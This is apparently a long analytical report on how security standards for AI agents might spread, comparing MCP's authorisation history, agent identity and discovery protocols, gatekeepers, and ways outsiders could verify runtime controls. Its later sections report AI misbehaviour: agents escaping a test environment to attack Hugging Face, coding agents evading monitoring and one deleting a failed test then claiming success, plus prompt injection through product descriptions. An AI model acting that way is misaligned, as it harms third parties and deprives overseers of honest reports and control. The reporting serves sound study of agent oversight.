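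Engineers call this ossification. The rules had always allowed for new versions, but nobody had regularly checked whether equipment followed those rules. Unlike in Arthur's model, hardly anyone had decided that the old version was more valuable.

GREASE, short for "Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility", continually checks that servers ignore values they don't recognize. It reserves a set of values that will never have a meaning, and browsers add a random selection of them to the lists of versions, ciphers and extensions they offer. A server that doesn't ignore them fails immediately with a popular browser, so its maker is likely to notice the fault before selling thousands of units. GREASE cannot repair equipment already in use, and it protects only the parts of the protocol where browsers insert the values.

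Agent controls could use something similar, but they would need a different rule for unfamiliar input. A TLS server should ignore what it does not recognise. If a program that approves an agent's actions did the same, an unfamiliar kind of action could go ahead unchecked. Refusing everything unfamiliar would be safer, but then each new feature would break older installations. Website certificates offer a compromise, in which issuers can mark an extension as critical. Software must reject a certificate if it doesn't understand a critical extension, but it can ignore any other extension it doesn't know. A runtime standard could mark new fields in the same way, so that older software would ignore a new timestamp format but block a new kind of payment.

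### The risk of waiting

Going without a security standard can also lock in a design. Early HTTP sent passwords in readable form and could not protect credit card numbers. According to Thaler and Aboba, security became an issue only after the web had succeeded. By then, millions of pages and much software were built for unencrypted connections.

Email is a clearer example. The 1982 standard for delivering mail included no check on the sender's address, and the IETF did not publish a specification for SPF until 2006. That gave unauthenticated email, which was technology A in Arthur's terms, a 24-year lead. During that time, people built mailing lists and forwarding services that relied on sending mail in someone else's name, and those services are still a reason not to publish a strict DMARC policy.

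Delaying a standard for agents may produce a better one, but developers will connect agents to tools in the meantime, and the later standard will have to displace whatever habits they form.

### How the Model Context Protocol changed its rules

MCP has already had both problems. Its first version did not require authentication. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to MCP's origins as a way to connect software on a user's own computer. People then started running MCP servers on the open internet.

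| Version | Main change to authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Nothing required |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 for remote connections, with automatic registration of new client applications recommended |
| June 2025 | A separate service can issue access tokens, and clients must say which server a token is for |
| November 2025 | Clients preferably identify themselves by a web address, with automatic registration as a fallback |
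| July 2026 | Automatic registration deprecated, and clients must check which service issued a response |

Specialists quickly noticed a flaw in the March 2025 rules. OAuth separates the service that issues access tokens from the server that accepts them. The rules had clients look for the token service at the MCP server's own address, so in effect every server had to do both jobs. In *Let's fix OAuth in MCP*, Parecki (2025) proposed that each server publish a small file saying where its token service is. He works on identity standards at Okta, which sells token services, but the separation had been part of OAuth for more than a decade. MCP adopted his approach in June, eleven weeks after his post (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A server built only to the March rules does not publish the file, so a client that follows only the June rules cannot find where to sign in.

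Automatic registration has been harder to get rid of. An agent application often connects to a server where it isn't registered, and Dynamic Client Registration lets it register itself on the spot. Parecki warned that this leaves registration open to anyone, with no record of who built the application, and that most commercial services would not allow it on their main systems. He thought it reasonable on a token service used only for MCP, but said that identifying an application by a web address would also work and would at least connect it to a domain. The web address did not become MCP's preferred method until November.

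By May 2026, Zhou and colleagues had found automatic registration on 1,118 of the 2,428 servers with OAuth. They tested 119 of these closely, and 96.6% had flaws in how they handled registration. This figure does not describe OAuth servers in general, because the sample included only servers that offered automatic registration. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) deprecated the method in July, but a feature has to stay for at least twelve months after deprecation. The method, which was MCP's preferred option for eight months, will therefore remain in the specification for at least 28 months.

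The July 2026 version also requires each request to contain everything the server needs. Previously, a client opened a session and attached the session's ID to each later request, which usually tied the client to one machine. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, servers that just look things up need only modest changes, while those that depend on sessions or long-running jobs may need a larger redesign. Clients also have to register again if a service moves to a different token issuer, because they can no longer reuse the old credentials.

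*MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) reports that all four of MCP's top-tier software kits supported the new version on its first day. MCP's maintainers replaced a central part of a very popular protocol after 20 months, so MCP is not stuck in the way that David thought typists were. It helped that many developers rely on a few official kits.

Running systems change more slowly. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that many clients still used a connection method that MCP had deprecated about six months earlier, and only 27.9% had adopted its replacement. Zhou and colleagues also found that 40.55% of 7,973 live servers let anyone use their tools without authentication. Most of the open servers they examined were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla,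 2026) reported that 91.8% of 414 servers tested in July lacked OAuth, although some may have used another form of authentication.

The Model Context Protocol specification still makes authorisation optional, but a hosting platform can require it. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found no unauthenticated servers on Smithery, which puts a sign-in service in front of all its customers' servers. Elsewhere, 35% of servers were unauthenticated, though that was only seven servers.

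For MCP, the flawed rule of March 2025 did less lasting damage than the earlier lack of any rule. The maintainers corrected the token service within months, but thousands of servers without authentication were still online a year and a half after MCP's launch.

### Actions that a tool-call hook cannot read

The two runtime standards appeared in the ten weeks between the release candidate and the final version of MCP's July rewrite, while MCP, the most common way of connecting agents, was still changing. Both rely heavily on the tool call. This works well when an agent asks to use a tool called "send payment" and gives an amount and a recipient, because a rule can check the amount against a limit and the recipient against a list.

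An agent that operates a screen may instead ask to click at a certain point. The hook receives two coordinates, and only the picture on the screen shows that the button there is labeled "Pay now". The company could have another model interpret the picture before the rule runs, but then the control depends on that model reading the page correctly. The company could also put the check in the payment system, where the amount and recipient are available again.

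Agents that use a terminal raise a similar problem. One command can start a script that deletes a hundred files, yet the hook may receive only the command. In *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, Willison (2026) recalls that MCP lost some of its appeal when it became clear that an agent with a terminal could do most of the same things more flexibly. He has returned to MCP partly because its tools are easier to audit and control. MCP's designers have extended this advantage to some graphical interfaces through MCP Apps, an optional extension in which a click inside a service's interface goes through the same consent and audit steps as a tool call. This helps only with services that build such an interface.

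In teams of agents, it is hard to keep track of where information came from. Suppose one agent reads the confidential pricing plan and gives a summary to a second agent, which posts it to the shared channel. The second agent's history contains no confidential document, so a rule can stop the post only if the summary keeps the "confidential" label. The Agent Control Standard has hooks for starting and stopping sub-agents, which should help when one company's software runs the whole team. If the second agent belongs to another company, that company has to preserve the label, and the first company has to trust it to do so.

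Tool-call hooks are still a reasonable starting point, since many business agents work through named tools. But if customers and auditors begin to treat a full set of hooks as proof of control, companies will have little reason to check actions that the hooks cannot interpret, which would be more harmful than getting locked into an awkward message format.

### Rival standards as waste and as experiment

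Arthur's examples can support either side of the argument over competing standards. In the first, if the first 90 people all choose A, the next person gets 19 if they prefer A and 17 if they prefer B. If the 90 split evenly, the next person gets only 14.5 whatever their taste, so even people who prefer B are better off with a single standard. In the second example, a single standard is the problem, because nobody discovers that B is better unless at least 30 people try it.

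Competition between designs is therefore wasteful when they are about equally good, but useful when they differ in ways that only experience can reveal. Thaler and Aboba ask whether the IETF should sometimes develop several alternatives and let the market choose, but they give no general answer. Arthur's argument implies that the market may choose badly if an early lead gives one design too large an advantage.

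Two social networks ran useful experiments with registration before MCP faced the problem. Mastodon used automatic registration and documented the trouble it caused, while Bluesky used web addresses. Both could experiment without committing everyone else to their designs. Parecki pointed MCP to the two examples in April 2025, and its maintainers eventually preferred Bluesky's approach. They would have saved work by studying the results sooner.

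The two runtime projects also make decisions in different places, and that difference is worth testing. A separate Guardian Agent is probably harder for a hijacked agent to tamper with, whereas Microsoft's policy engine runs inside the host and can probably answer faster. A year or two of use at different companies could show how much each advantage matters. But there is little to learn from one project calling a verdict "modify" and the other calling it "transform". The projects could agree on names and still compete on where the decision takes place.

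### What to fix and what to leave replaceable

MCP's maintainers come closest to arguing for fixing some parts of a standard early and leaving others open. Their release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) fixed the names of three fields used to trace a request across systems. Several tools already used those names, and a shared spelling lets a company combine records from all of them. New features can start as optional extensions with their own version numbers and may never become part of the core. The maintainers also moved Tasks, a feature for long-running work, out of the core because production use showed it needed a redesign.

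For agent controls, this approach would standardize message formats, identifiers and log fields first. Maintainers can usually add a missing field to a log format, but two companies that use different names for the same agent may be unable to reconstruct what happened. Policies, risk categories and the models that judge actions should stay replaceable, because a policy reflects what a company considers dangerous at the time and better judging models appear every few months. Risk categories need particular care when a law refers to a standard, as the EU AI Act does, because changing them may then require an official procedure.

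This division lets Chrome retire P-256 keys without replacing the certificate format, because each certificate identifies the kind of key it uses. WEP didn't allow such a change because it tied its format to one cipher.

Message formats can also be fixed too early. MCP's opening handshake was part of its message format, and the maintainers removed it after 20 months. They also deprecated MCP's own logging feature and now recommend OpenTelemetry for structured records. The parts that needed the least correction had usually already worked elsewhere. OAuth's division of roles was more than ten years old, and the names of the trace fields were already in use. This suggests that agent standards can safely build on OAuth, OpenTelemetry and OCSF now, but that the lists of hooks and verdicts, which are newer, will probably need to change.

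## Whether anyone can do for agents what browsers did for websites

The first difference between the competing explanations is whether anyone can turn away uncontrolled agents without losing too much by doing so. If someone can, agent controls could spread the way HTTPS did. If not, adoption will depend on how companies themselves benefit from the controls and what the law requires.

Browser makers and mailbox providers had four advantages. Most traffic passed through a few of them, so websites and bulk senders couldn't avoid them. Their software could detect non-compliance automatically, for example by checking whether a page arrived over HTTPS. They could increase penalties gradually, with browsers moving from a label to a permission prompt and mailbox providers from a temporary error to a rejection. Their users stayed, partly because the strictest penalties came only when they would affect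 few sites or messages.

Several kinds of company, including content networks such as Cloudflare, could try to do for agents what browsers did for websites, but none meets all four conditions.

| Candidate | Hard to avoid | Detects violations automatically | Can penalise by degrees | Users would stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Partly | Only in agents they run themselves | Yes | Developers can switch models |
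| Cloud platforms for agents | Partly | Yes, in agents they host | Yes | Moving is slow but possible |
| Agent frameworks | No | Yes, until someone edits the code | Yes | Developers can copy the code |
| Tool registries | No | Partly | Yes | Agents can reach tools directly |
| Phone app stores | Yes, on phones | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Websites and content networks | Partly | Only if the agent identifies itself | Yes | Depends on the site |
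| Card networks | Yes, for purchases | Only for registered agents | Yes | Yes |
| Large buyers and insurers | No | Rarely | Yes | Often |

### Signed requests and Web Bot Auth

A website has to recognise an agent before it can refuse it. Programs usually identify themselves in a line of text that any other program can copy. Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare engineers proposed in 2025 and an IETF working group took up, uses a cryptographic signature instead:

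1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a standard address on its own domain.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers the name of the website and an expiry time, so nobody can reuse it on another site or much later.
3. The website, or its content network, fetches the public key, checks the signature and applies whatever rule it has for that operator.

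OpenAI has signed its ChatGPT agent's requests since July 2025, and Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud division can check such signatures. Cloudflare alone serves roughly a fifth of all websites, so a few content networks could apply a rule to much of the web. But a valid signature shows only who operates the agent, not whether a customer authorised it or whether anything restrains it.

A missing signature also doesn't show that a visitor is an agent, because people don't sign their requests either. An agent that uses an ordinary browser can look like a person, so the website has to guess from clues such as mouse movements and the network address, whereas Chrome doesn't have to guess whether a site uses HTTPS. Suppose a site gets a million visits, 2% from unsigned agents and the rest from people, and its detector flags 90% of the agent visits and 1% of the human ones. It would flag 18,000 agent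 visits and 9,800 human visits, so more than a third of the flagged visits would be human.

Websites therefore need mild penalties, such as a puzzle, a slower connection or access to public pages only. Even these can reduce sales. If agents place 10% of a small shop's orders and four in five of those orders come from unsigned agents, refusing those agents puts 8% of orders at risk. If half of the affected customers come back and place their orders themselves, the shop loses 4% of its orders, perhaps to a competitor that lets agents in. A very large shop can expect a larger share of these customers to come back.

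### Amazon and Muse

Amazon was willing to take that risk. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can make purchases when its user authorises them. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported on 20 September that Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon.com from the assistant entirely, then blocked it over security, privacy and transparency concerns.

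According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Meta had declined the request. Amazon said that Muse then entered its store, captured customers' credentials and shopped without disclosing that it was an agent or which company ran it. When Muse tries to shop there now, Amazon displays a pop-up stating that the agent is not authorised. An Amazon spokesman said that outside shopping applications should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part.

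Meta had said that Muse could not directly access passwords or payment methods. The agent runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and users' credentials are kept in a separate secure store and never passed to the AI model. TechSpot thought Amazon's account partly contradicted this, but both could be true, because Meta's systems can collect and store a password without passing it to the model. Amazon would still have reason to object, because another company would then hold its customers' passwords.

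Amazon had other targets besides Muse. It had earlier threatened the AI company Perplexity over its Comet browser, and sued the company in November 2025. It was also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

### What the Personal Agent Protocol requires

On 6 October, 16 days after the report of the block, Meta and Sierra announced the Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy. Sierra sells AI agents that deal with companies' customers. Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and several other companies joined the launch. Work on the protocol had probably begun before the dispute, because a draft appeared three days later.

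According to the official Personal Agent Protocol website, a company either blocks an agent or lets it sign in as the customer and do anything the customer can. The protocol's sponsors want to replace this all-or-nothing choice. Under the protocol, an airline could let any agent search for flights, show bookings only after the customer signs in, and require the customer's approval for a purchase. The customer could also let the agent see a booking but not change it.

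The official website illustrates the process with a customer who wants to return a jacket:

1. The agent reads poppy.json, a file at a standard address on the shop's website. It lists the shop's sign-in service, the permissions an agent can request, and ways to reach the shop.
2. The agent checks that the sign-in service names the shop's domain in return, which makes it harder for a forger to pair a shop with somebody else's service.
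3. It opens a session without signing in and asks the shop's own agent about returns.
4. When the shop needs to see the order, the customer signs in on the shop's page through OAuth and chooses what access to grant.
5. The agent continues with that access until it expires or the customer or shop withdraws it. The same session covers the shop's web pages, its programming interfaces and conversations with its agent.

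The October draft had only two general permissions, read and write, but version 1.0 lets companies define narrower ones. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, includes a sample file with separate permissions for seeing orders, changing orders and managing saved addresses. The file also marks whether a permission exposes personal data or allows irreversible changes.

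*Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software that implements the first draft and builds some protection into the sign-in. The software ties each access token to a key held by the agent, so a thief who steals only the token can't use it. It also gives the user a different identifier at each company, so companies can't use the identifier to match their records. An extension called Operations lets the user approve one exact version of a proposed action before the agent confirms it, so the approval no longer applies if the shop changes the terms. However, signed approvals and payments tied to them were still on the protocol's roadmap when version 1.0 came out.

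Under the protocol, an agent can still sign in with the customer's email address and password if the company allows it. The protocol also does not cover what the agent's own software checks before acting, so an agent could comply fully and have no runtime control.

The protocol spread quickly, at least nominally. Sierra's *Bret Taylor*, a page about the company's co-founder with a list of its announcements, dates version 1.0 to 13 November. By then the protocol was enabled for all Muse users and every Shopify merchant, and it had more than 100 design partners. Muse now looks for the file first on every site it visits. Shopify publishes the file automatically, so a count of shops that have one would mostly measure Shopify's decision, much as Cloudflare's default explains the spread of error reporting.

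The files were also out of date. When PyTorchKR looked at three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury on 17 November, all four had files for version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0. An agent that supports only 1.0 could not use them. Among the companies presented as live users, Mercury offered balance checks and transfers, and Turkish Airlines offered flight and booking searches. Synchrony, a consumer finance company, was still exploring what to do.

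### Who stayed out, and the contest over discovery

poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, found no mention of Amazon, Anthropic or Google among the partners announced by 11 October. OpenAI had joined on 9 October, along with Cloudflare, Mastercard and Visa. Taylor also sits on OpenAI's board and was once Facebook's chief technology officer, so some of the main supporters already knew each other well.

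Partners that join can still support other protocols. Visa and Cloudflare have their own Trusted Agent Protocol for identifying agents, which poppy.md describes as highly similar. Instinct, one of Poppy's launch partners, helped create another close rival called PACT. The IETF also has competing proposals. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes signed requests that can carry an agent's identity alone or involve up to four parties in deciding on access. A website that required one particular credential would therefore turn away many well-run agents that used another.

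Discovery could also become a point of control. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* separates three tasks: finding where to connect, learning what a service offers, and deciding whom to trust. A short record in the domain name system can handle the first, and a file such as poppy.json can handle the second. Deciding whom to trust is harder, because anybody can publish both. A company that ran a widely used directory could leave out services with poor security, much as a search engine can rank insecure websites lower.

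Nobody yet has the position with agents that browsers had with websites. Southern (2026), in *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec*, reported in June that a coalition including Google, Microsoft and GitHub had published Agentic Resource Discovery, a draft for finding and verifying tools. Google therefore supports one discovery scheme while Meta and Sierra promote another. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, a consultant's commentary, argues that the money and power in an open standard tend to go to whoever runs discovery, sets the default permissions and sees the sessions. He expects most customers to accept the recommended permissions. If they do, whoever writes those defaults will matter more than the choice the protocol formally gives customers.

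### Security check or exclusion of rivals

Many of the candidates sell agents themselves. Amazon has its own shopping assistants, Google and Microsoft sell agents and run clouds, and Meta helps lead the protocol its own agent uses. If these companies controlled a security check, they could also use it to keep competitors out.

Amazon has a serious security case. An agent with a customer's password can usually see past orders, change delivery addresses and spend money on saved cards. If the agent doesn't identify itself, Amazon may find it hard to distinguish from a thief using a stolen password. Someone could also plant instructions in a product description to trick the agent into buying the wrong thing. A breach of Meta's password store could expose many Amazon accounts at once.

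The evidence that Amazon has a commercial motive is circumstantial but considerable. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in the previous year, about a tenth of its revenue, and an agent that goes straight to a product gives advertisers little to pay for. Amazon also asked Meta to leave its store out altogether, which goes well beyond asking Muse to identify itself. Amazon's cloud division can already verify signed agents, so the company has at least part of what it would need to admit them conditionally.

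Amazon's conduct elsewhere is mixed evidence. Its Buy for Me feature uses an agent to buy from other companies' websites. Around the start of 2026, independent retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products through the feature without asking. Amazon replied that they could opt out. It can fairly say that it honours such requests and that Meta refused one, but it evidently did not think an agent always needs a shop's permission.

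The risks justify requiring agents to identify themselves and use limited permissions, but not keeping out an agent that does both. The commercial motive better explains that exclusion. Amazon's absence from the Personal Agent Protocol in early October doesn't establish its motive, because the draft was days old and a competitor had helped write it. A better test would be whether Amazon admits any outside agent that meets published security conditions.

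Amazon's block on Meta's Muse can spread a security standard only if meeting that standard would get Muse back into the store. Chrome's warnings pushed websites to adopt HTTPS because any site could remove the warnings by doing so. If no security measure would lift Amazon's block, the block gives Meta no reason to adopt one, and it may even encourage agent makers to hide their agents better.

### Card networks

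The card networks have more reason to admit agents, because they earn money when agents buy things. The networks are also hard for shops to avoid. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent signs its requests, and the signature indicates whether it is browsing or paying. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives registered agents special payment tokens. But an unregistered agent can still type a card number into a checkout page, and the payment will look to the network like an ordinary online purchase.

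Networks could make registration worthwhile by changing who pays for fraud. IBM's *AI shops, so you don’t drop* calls accountability for fraudulent purchases a central concern of AP2, a Google payment protocol that can extend A2A. AP2 uses signed records called mandates. One states what the customer wants, such as running shoes for under $100, and another fixes the exact items and price. If the customer disputes the purchase, the bank can compare what the customer authorised with what the agent bought.

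If a customer denies authorising an agent's purchase, a card network could make the shop bear the loss if it had accepted an unregistered agent, or the customer's bank bear it if the shop had a valid mandate. The networks used a similar rule to spread chip cards in the United States. From October 2015, shops that couldn't read chips generally became liable for counterfeit-card fraud that a chip reader would have prevented. This gave shops a reason to upgrade even though the networks didn't refuse their transactions. By 2019, about 80% of US storefronts accepted chip cards, according to Visa.

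The card networks' approach would be harder to apply to agents, because a bank can see whether a card has a chip but often can't tell whether an agent used the card. Card networks also have no say over an agent that deletes a database or leaks a pricing plan.

### Platforms, model providers and app stores

Only the company that runs an agent's software can directly see whether a runtime check happens before each action. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell cloud services that host agents, could first warn customers whose agents have no policy file and later refuse to run those agents. Customers already pay for convenience and would probably tolerate a modest requirement, but those who objected could run their agents on an ordinary rented server. An open-source agent framework has even less power, because a developer can delete the check from the code.

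Model providers can cut customers off. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of its direct supply of models from Windsurf, a coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. Anthropic did this for commercial reasons and did not claim that Windsurf was unsafe. But a provider usually can't tell whether a customer's software checks the actions the model proposes, so it can reliably enforce runtime control only in its own agents. Developers who dislike a provider's rules can also switch to another model.

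Apple and Google have more power over phone apps. In November 2025, Apple began requiring apps to disclose when they share personal data with outside AI services and to get the user's permission first. It could also require agent apps to ask before making a purchase. App reviewers can test whether that prompt appears, but much of an agent's work happens on remote servers they don't see. Tool registries have less power, because an agent that knows a tool's address doesn't need the registry. Smithery could require sign-in for every MCP server it hosted, but it had no control over servers hosted elsewhere.

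### Buyers and insurers

Large corporate buyers can refuse suppliers whose agents lack controls. Insurers can charge more, exclude certain losses or decline cover. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude claims arising from generative AI. An insurer could remove such an exclusion for a company that blocks dangerous actions, which would give the company a financial reason to do more than log them.

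Insurers have imposed a similar kind of requirement. Around 2021, many began to require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password, before selling insurance against cyberattacks. They often relied on the applicant's word. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had said it used multi-factor authentication for administrators. After a ransomware attack, Travelers found that the company had used it only on its firewall. The company agreed to the cancellation. A browser would have detected an equivalent failure in a website on the first visit.

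### Agents that need no gatekeeper

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters have been published) and build an agent around it. They need no account with a model provider, app store or agent platform, and they can remove any checks included in the agent framework. If the agent only reads and changes files on its owner's computer, there may be no gatekeeper that can require security controls.

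An AI agent encounters more gatekeepers when it deals with other people and companies. Websites can challenge it, banks can ask it to sign in, and card networks can decline its purchases. If it sends thousands of emails a day to Gmail users, it must follow Gmail's rules for bulk senders. If its owner rents the hardware it runs on, the cloud company can close the account. These gatekeepers can limit some kinds of harm without knowing which model the agent uses. But an agent using a browser where its owner is already signed in may get past many of them.

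Under Web Bot Auth, a hobbyist can also identify a private agent by creating a key and publishing it on a personal domain, without paying a large company. The signature would be as valid as OpenAI's, but a website would know nothing about the hobbyist. If websites admit only operators they already recognise, hobbyists with harmless agents will face much the same difficulties as people who run their own mail servers. Criminals would have less reason to sign and could keep imitating human visitors.

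## Whether outsiders can tell that an agent control is working

A company that can turn away uncontrolled agents still has to identify them. Chrome detects whether a website uses HTTPS by connecting to it, and anyone can look up a domain's DMARC record. But a runtime control sits inside the operator's own systems. When an agent asks a bank to make a payment, the bank receives the same request whether a policy engine approved it or the operator doesn't have one.

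Gatekeepers therefore can't automatically penalise a missing runtime control the way browsers penalise missing encryption. Regulators have a similar difficulty. The Department of Homeland Security could check compliance with its 2017 email order by scanning federal domains, and so could any security vendor. But to check the runtime controls on federal agencies' AI agents, the department would have to send inspectors or take the agencies' word.

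Outsiders sometimes learn that a control has failed only when the failure harms them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI confirmed its involvement.

If buyers can't tell whether a control works, good controls can become unprofitable to sell. George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for used cars. Suppose a working control is worth $50,000 a year to a customer and costs the vendor $30,000 to run, but the customer can't tell it from one that does nothing. If the customer thinks half of all vendors sell the working kind, it will pay at most $25,000. Honest vendors lose money at that price, even though the customer would have paid $40,000 for a control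 it could check.

### How public logs exposed false certificates

Website certificates once had a similar problem. If a certificate authority issued a certificate for google.com to the wrong person, Google might never find out. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used one to intercept connections to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar detected the break-in in July but did not disclose it. The public learned of it in late August, after an Iranian user asked on a help forum why Chrome was showing a warning. Chrome showed the warning because it happened to have a built-in list of the keys Google really used.

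Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which the IETF published as an experimental specification in 2013. It works roughly like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a near-final version to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
3. The authority attaches the timestamps to the certificate.
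4. The browser refuses any certificate that lacks timestamps from enough logs it recognises.
5. Domain owners, or services working for them, search the logs for certificates in their names.

A log's operator can't secretly remove an entry. The log's software computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each certificate, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single root hash remains. The operator signs and publishes the root, which would change if any certificate did. To prove that a certificate is among n entries, the operator has to supply only about log₂ n hashes, or about 30 if the log holds a billion certificates. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's. An operator could still show different logs to different people, so observers need to compare the roots they receive.

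The Chrome team introduced the requirement in stages, starting in 2015 with "extended validation" certificates, for which the authority also checks the owner's legal identity. That September, Google searched the logs and found one for google.com that it had never requested. The issuer was Thawte, a brand of Symantec, then one of the largest authorities. Symantec said employees had created the certificate as a test, and reported 23 such certificates in all. Google's engineers found more within minutes by searching the logs. Symantec looked again and reported another 164 certificates for real domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

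The public log exposed the practice, even though Symantec had outside audits every year. Google made Symantec log all its new certificates from June 2016. After more problems emerged in 2017, Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates in stages, finishing in October 2018. By then Chrome required logging for new certificates from every public authority. Apple introduced a similar rule that month, and Firefox followed in 2025.

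Logging doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and it helps only if somebody reads the log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service. Cloudflare offers its customers alerts about new certificates in the logs, but it didn't notice the Fina certificates until outsiders pointed them out in September 2025.

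Agent operators couldn't copy this system directly. A certificate is meant to be public, while a log of an agent's actions may contain customers' names, prices and confidential documents.

### Signed identities and action records

Operators can also give their agents a signed identity, as in Web Bot Auth. This lets a website hold the operator responsible, but it doesn't show that anything restrains the agent.

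Signed records of actions can show more. In the Agent Control Standard's session record, each hash is computed from the new entry and the previous hash, so anyone who alters entry 40 of 100 has to recompute the last 61 hashes. An operator that holds the whole record can do this in under a second, and nobody could detect the change from the record alone. But if the operator had already sent the 60th hash to its customer, the customer could see that it no longer matched the record.

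A record may be false from the start even if nobody alters it, so an agent's own account of its work is a poor basis for one. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions for the research group Transluce. Coding agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them and severely evaded monitoring in a similar share. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests were converted. The host carries out the agent's calls, so it is safer for the host to write the record.

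Missing log entries are harder to deal with. A certificate authority gains little by keeping a certificate out of the logs, because browsers will reject it. A bank could create the same incentive by accepting an agent's payment request only if it comes with a receipt from an independent log. The log could store a hash of the action without its contents. But when an agent deletes files on its operator's own servers, no outside party is involved who could demand a receipt.

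Common log formats also omit some of what an investigator would need. The research firm Forrester examined the AI extensions to OpenTelemetry in spring 2026, when they were still experimental. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) concluded that such formats could describe what happened during an agent's run, but not which business policy applied to it.

### Hardware attestation

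Hardware attestation can show outsiders what software a remote machine is running. Some server chips can run a program in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner normally can't read or change. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Outsiders can verify the signature and check whether the hash matches that of a program they trust.

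Apple combines attestation with a public log in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple logs the hash of every software version the servers run, and phones send data only to servers that attest to running a logged version. Researchers can inspect the published software and have good reason to believe that the same software handles real requests.

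An agent operator could attest to its policy engine and policy file in the same way. The attestation would also have to cover the host, which carries out the engine's verdicts. The credential that authorises payments would have to exist only inside the protected area. Otherwise the operator could run the attested agent but make payments from another machine.

Hardware protections can also be broken. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD systems using equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which rules out most outsiders but not a dishonest operator with its own servers.

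### Conformance tests

A conformance test gives software a fixed input and compares the result with what the specification requires. Microsoft uses such tests on its software kits. Passing shows that a product implements the specification correctly, but it is weak evidence of safety, because an engine loaded with a policy that permits everything would pass by correctly returning "allow" every time.

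A buyer can learn more by testing the installed system. For example, the buyer could put a dummy pricing plan labelled "confidential" in a trial workspace, ask the agent to post it to a channel that includes an outsider, and see whether the message appears. This tests the hook, the policy and the host together, though only in one situation on one day.

### Payment-card audits

Outsiders who can't inspect a control themselves can rely on an auditor. The card networks have done this for two decades under PCI DSS, their shared security standard. An approved assessor typically examines the largest merchants every year, while most smaller ones complete a self-assessment questionnaire.

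Several companies passed shortly before, or even during, a major theft of card data.

| Company | Passed its assessment | Theft | Card numbers exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannaford Brothers, a supermarket chain | February 2008 | December 2007 to March 2008 | 4.2 million |
| Heartland, a payment processor | April 2008 | 2008 | About 130 million |
| Target, a retailer | September 2013 | November to December 2013 | About 40 million |

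Hannaford's certificate was dated 27 February 2008, the same day it heard that thieves were using its customers' cards.

Visa's head of risk said in 2009 that investigators had not yet found any company compliant at the time of its breach. Verizon, which investigated many of the thefts, said much the same for years afterwards. This claim defends the rules but does little to show that the audits worked. If a certified company was not compliant when the thieves got in, either the assessor had missed something or the company had lapsed since, and anyone relying on the certificate was misled either way. The claim is also hard to refute, because an investigator who knows how the thieves got in can usually find a requirement that the company had neglected.

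Lapses were common. In 2015, Verizon reported that only 28.6% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing.

The audits may still have helped. Three famous breaches are few compared with the number of companies that passed, and nobody knows how many more there would have been without assessments. Verizon also found that breached companies met fewer of the requirements than the others it assessed, which suggests that the requirements themselves help. But the merchant chooses and pays the assessor, so a strict one may lose business. The assessor also examines only a sample of systems once a year, while an operator may change its agents' models, tools and policies every week.

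### METR's access to Anthropic

AI companies have also begun to admit outside reviewers. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the risk report Anthropic released in August. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

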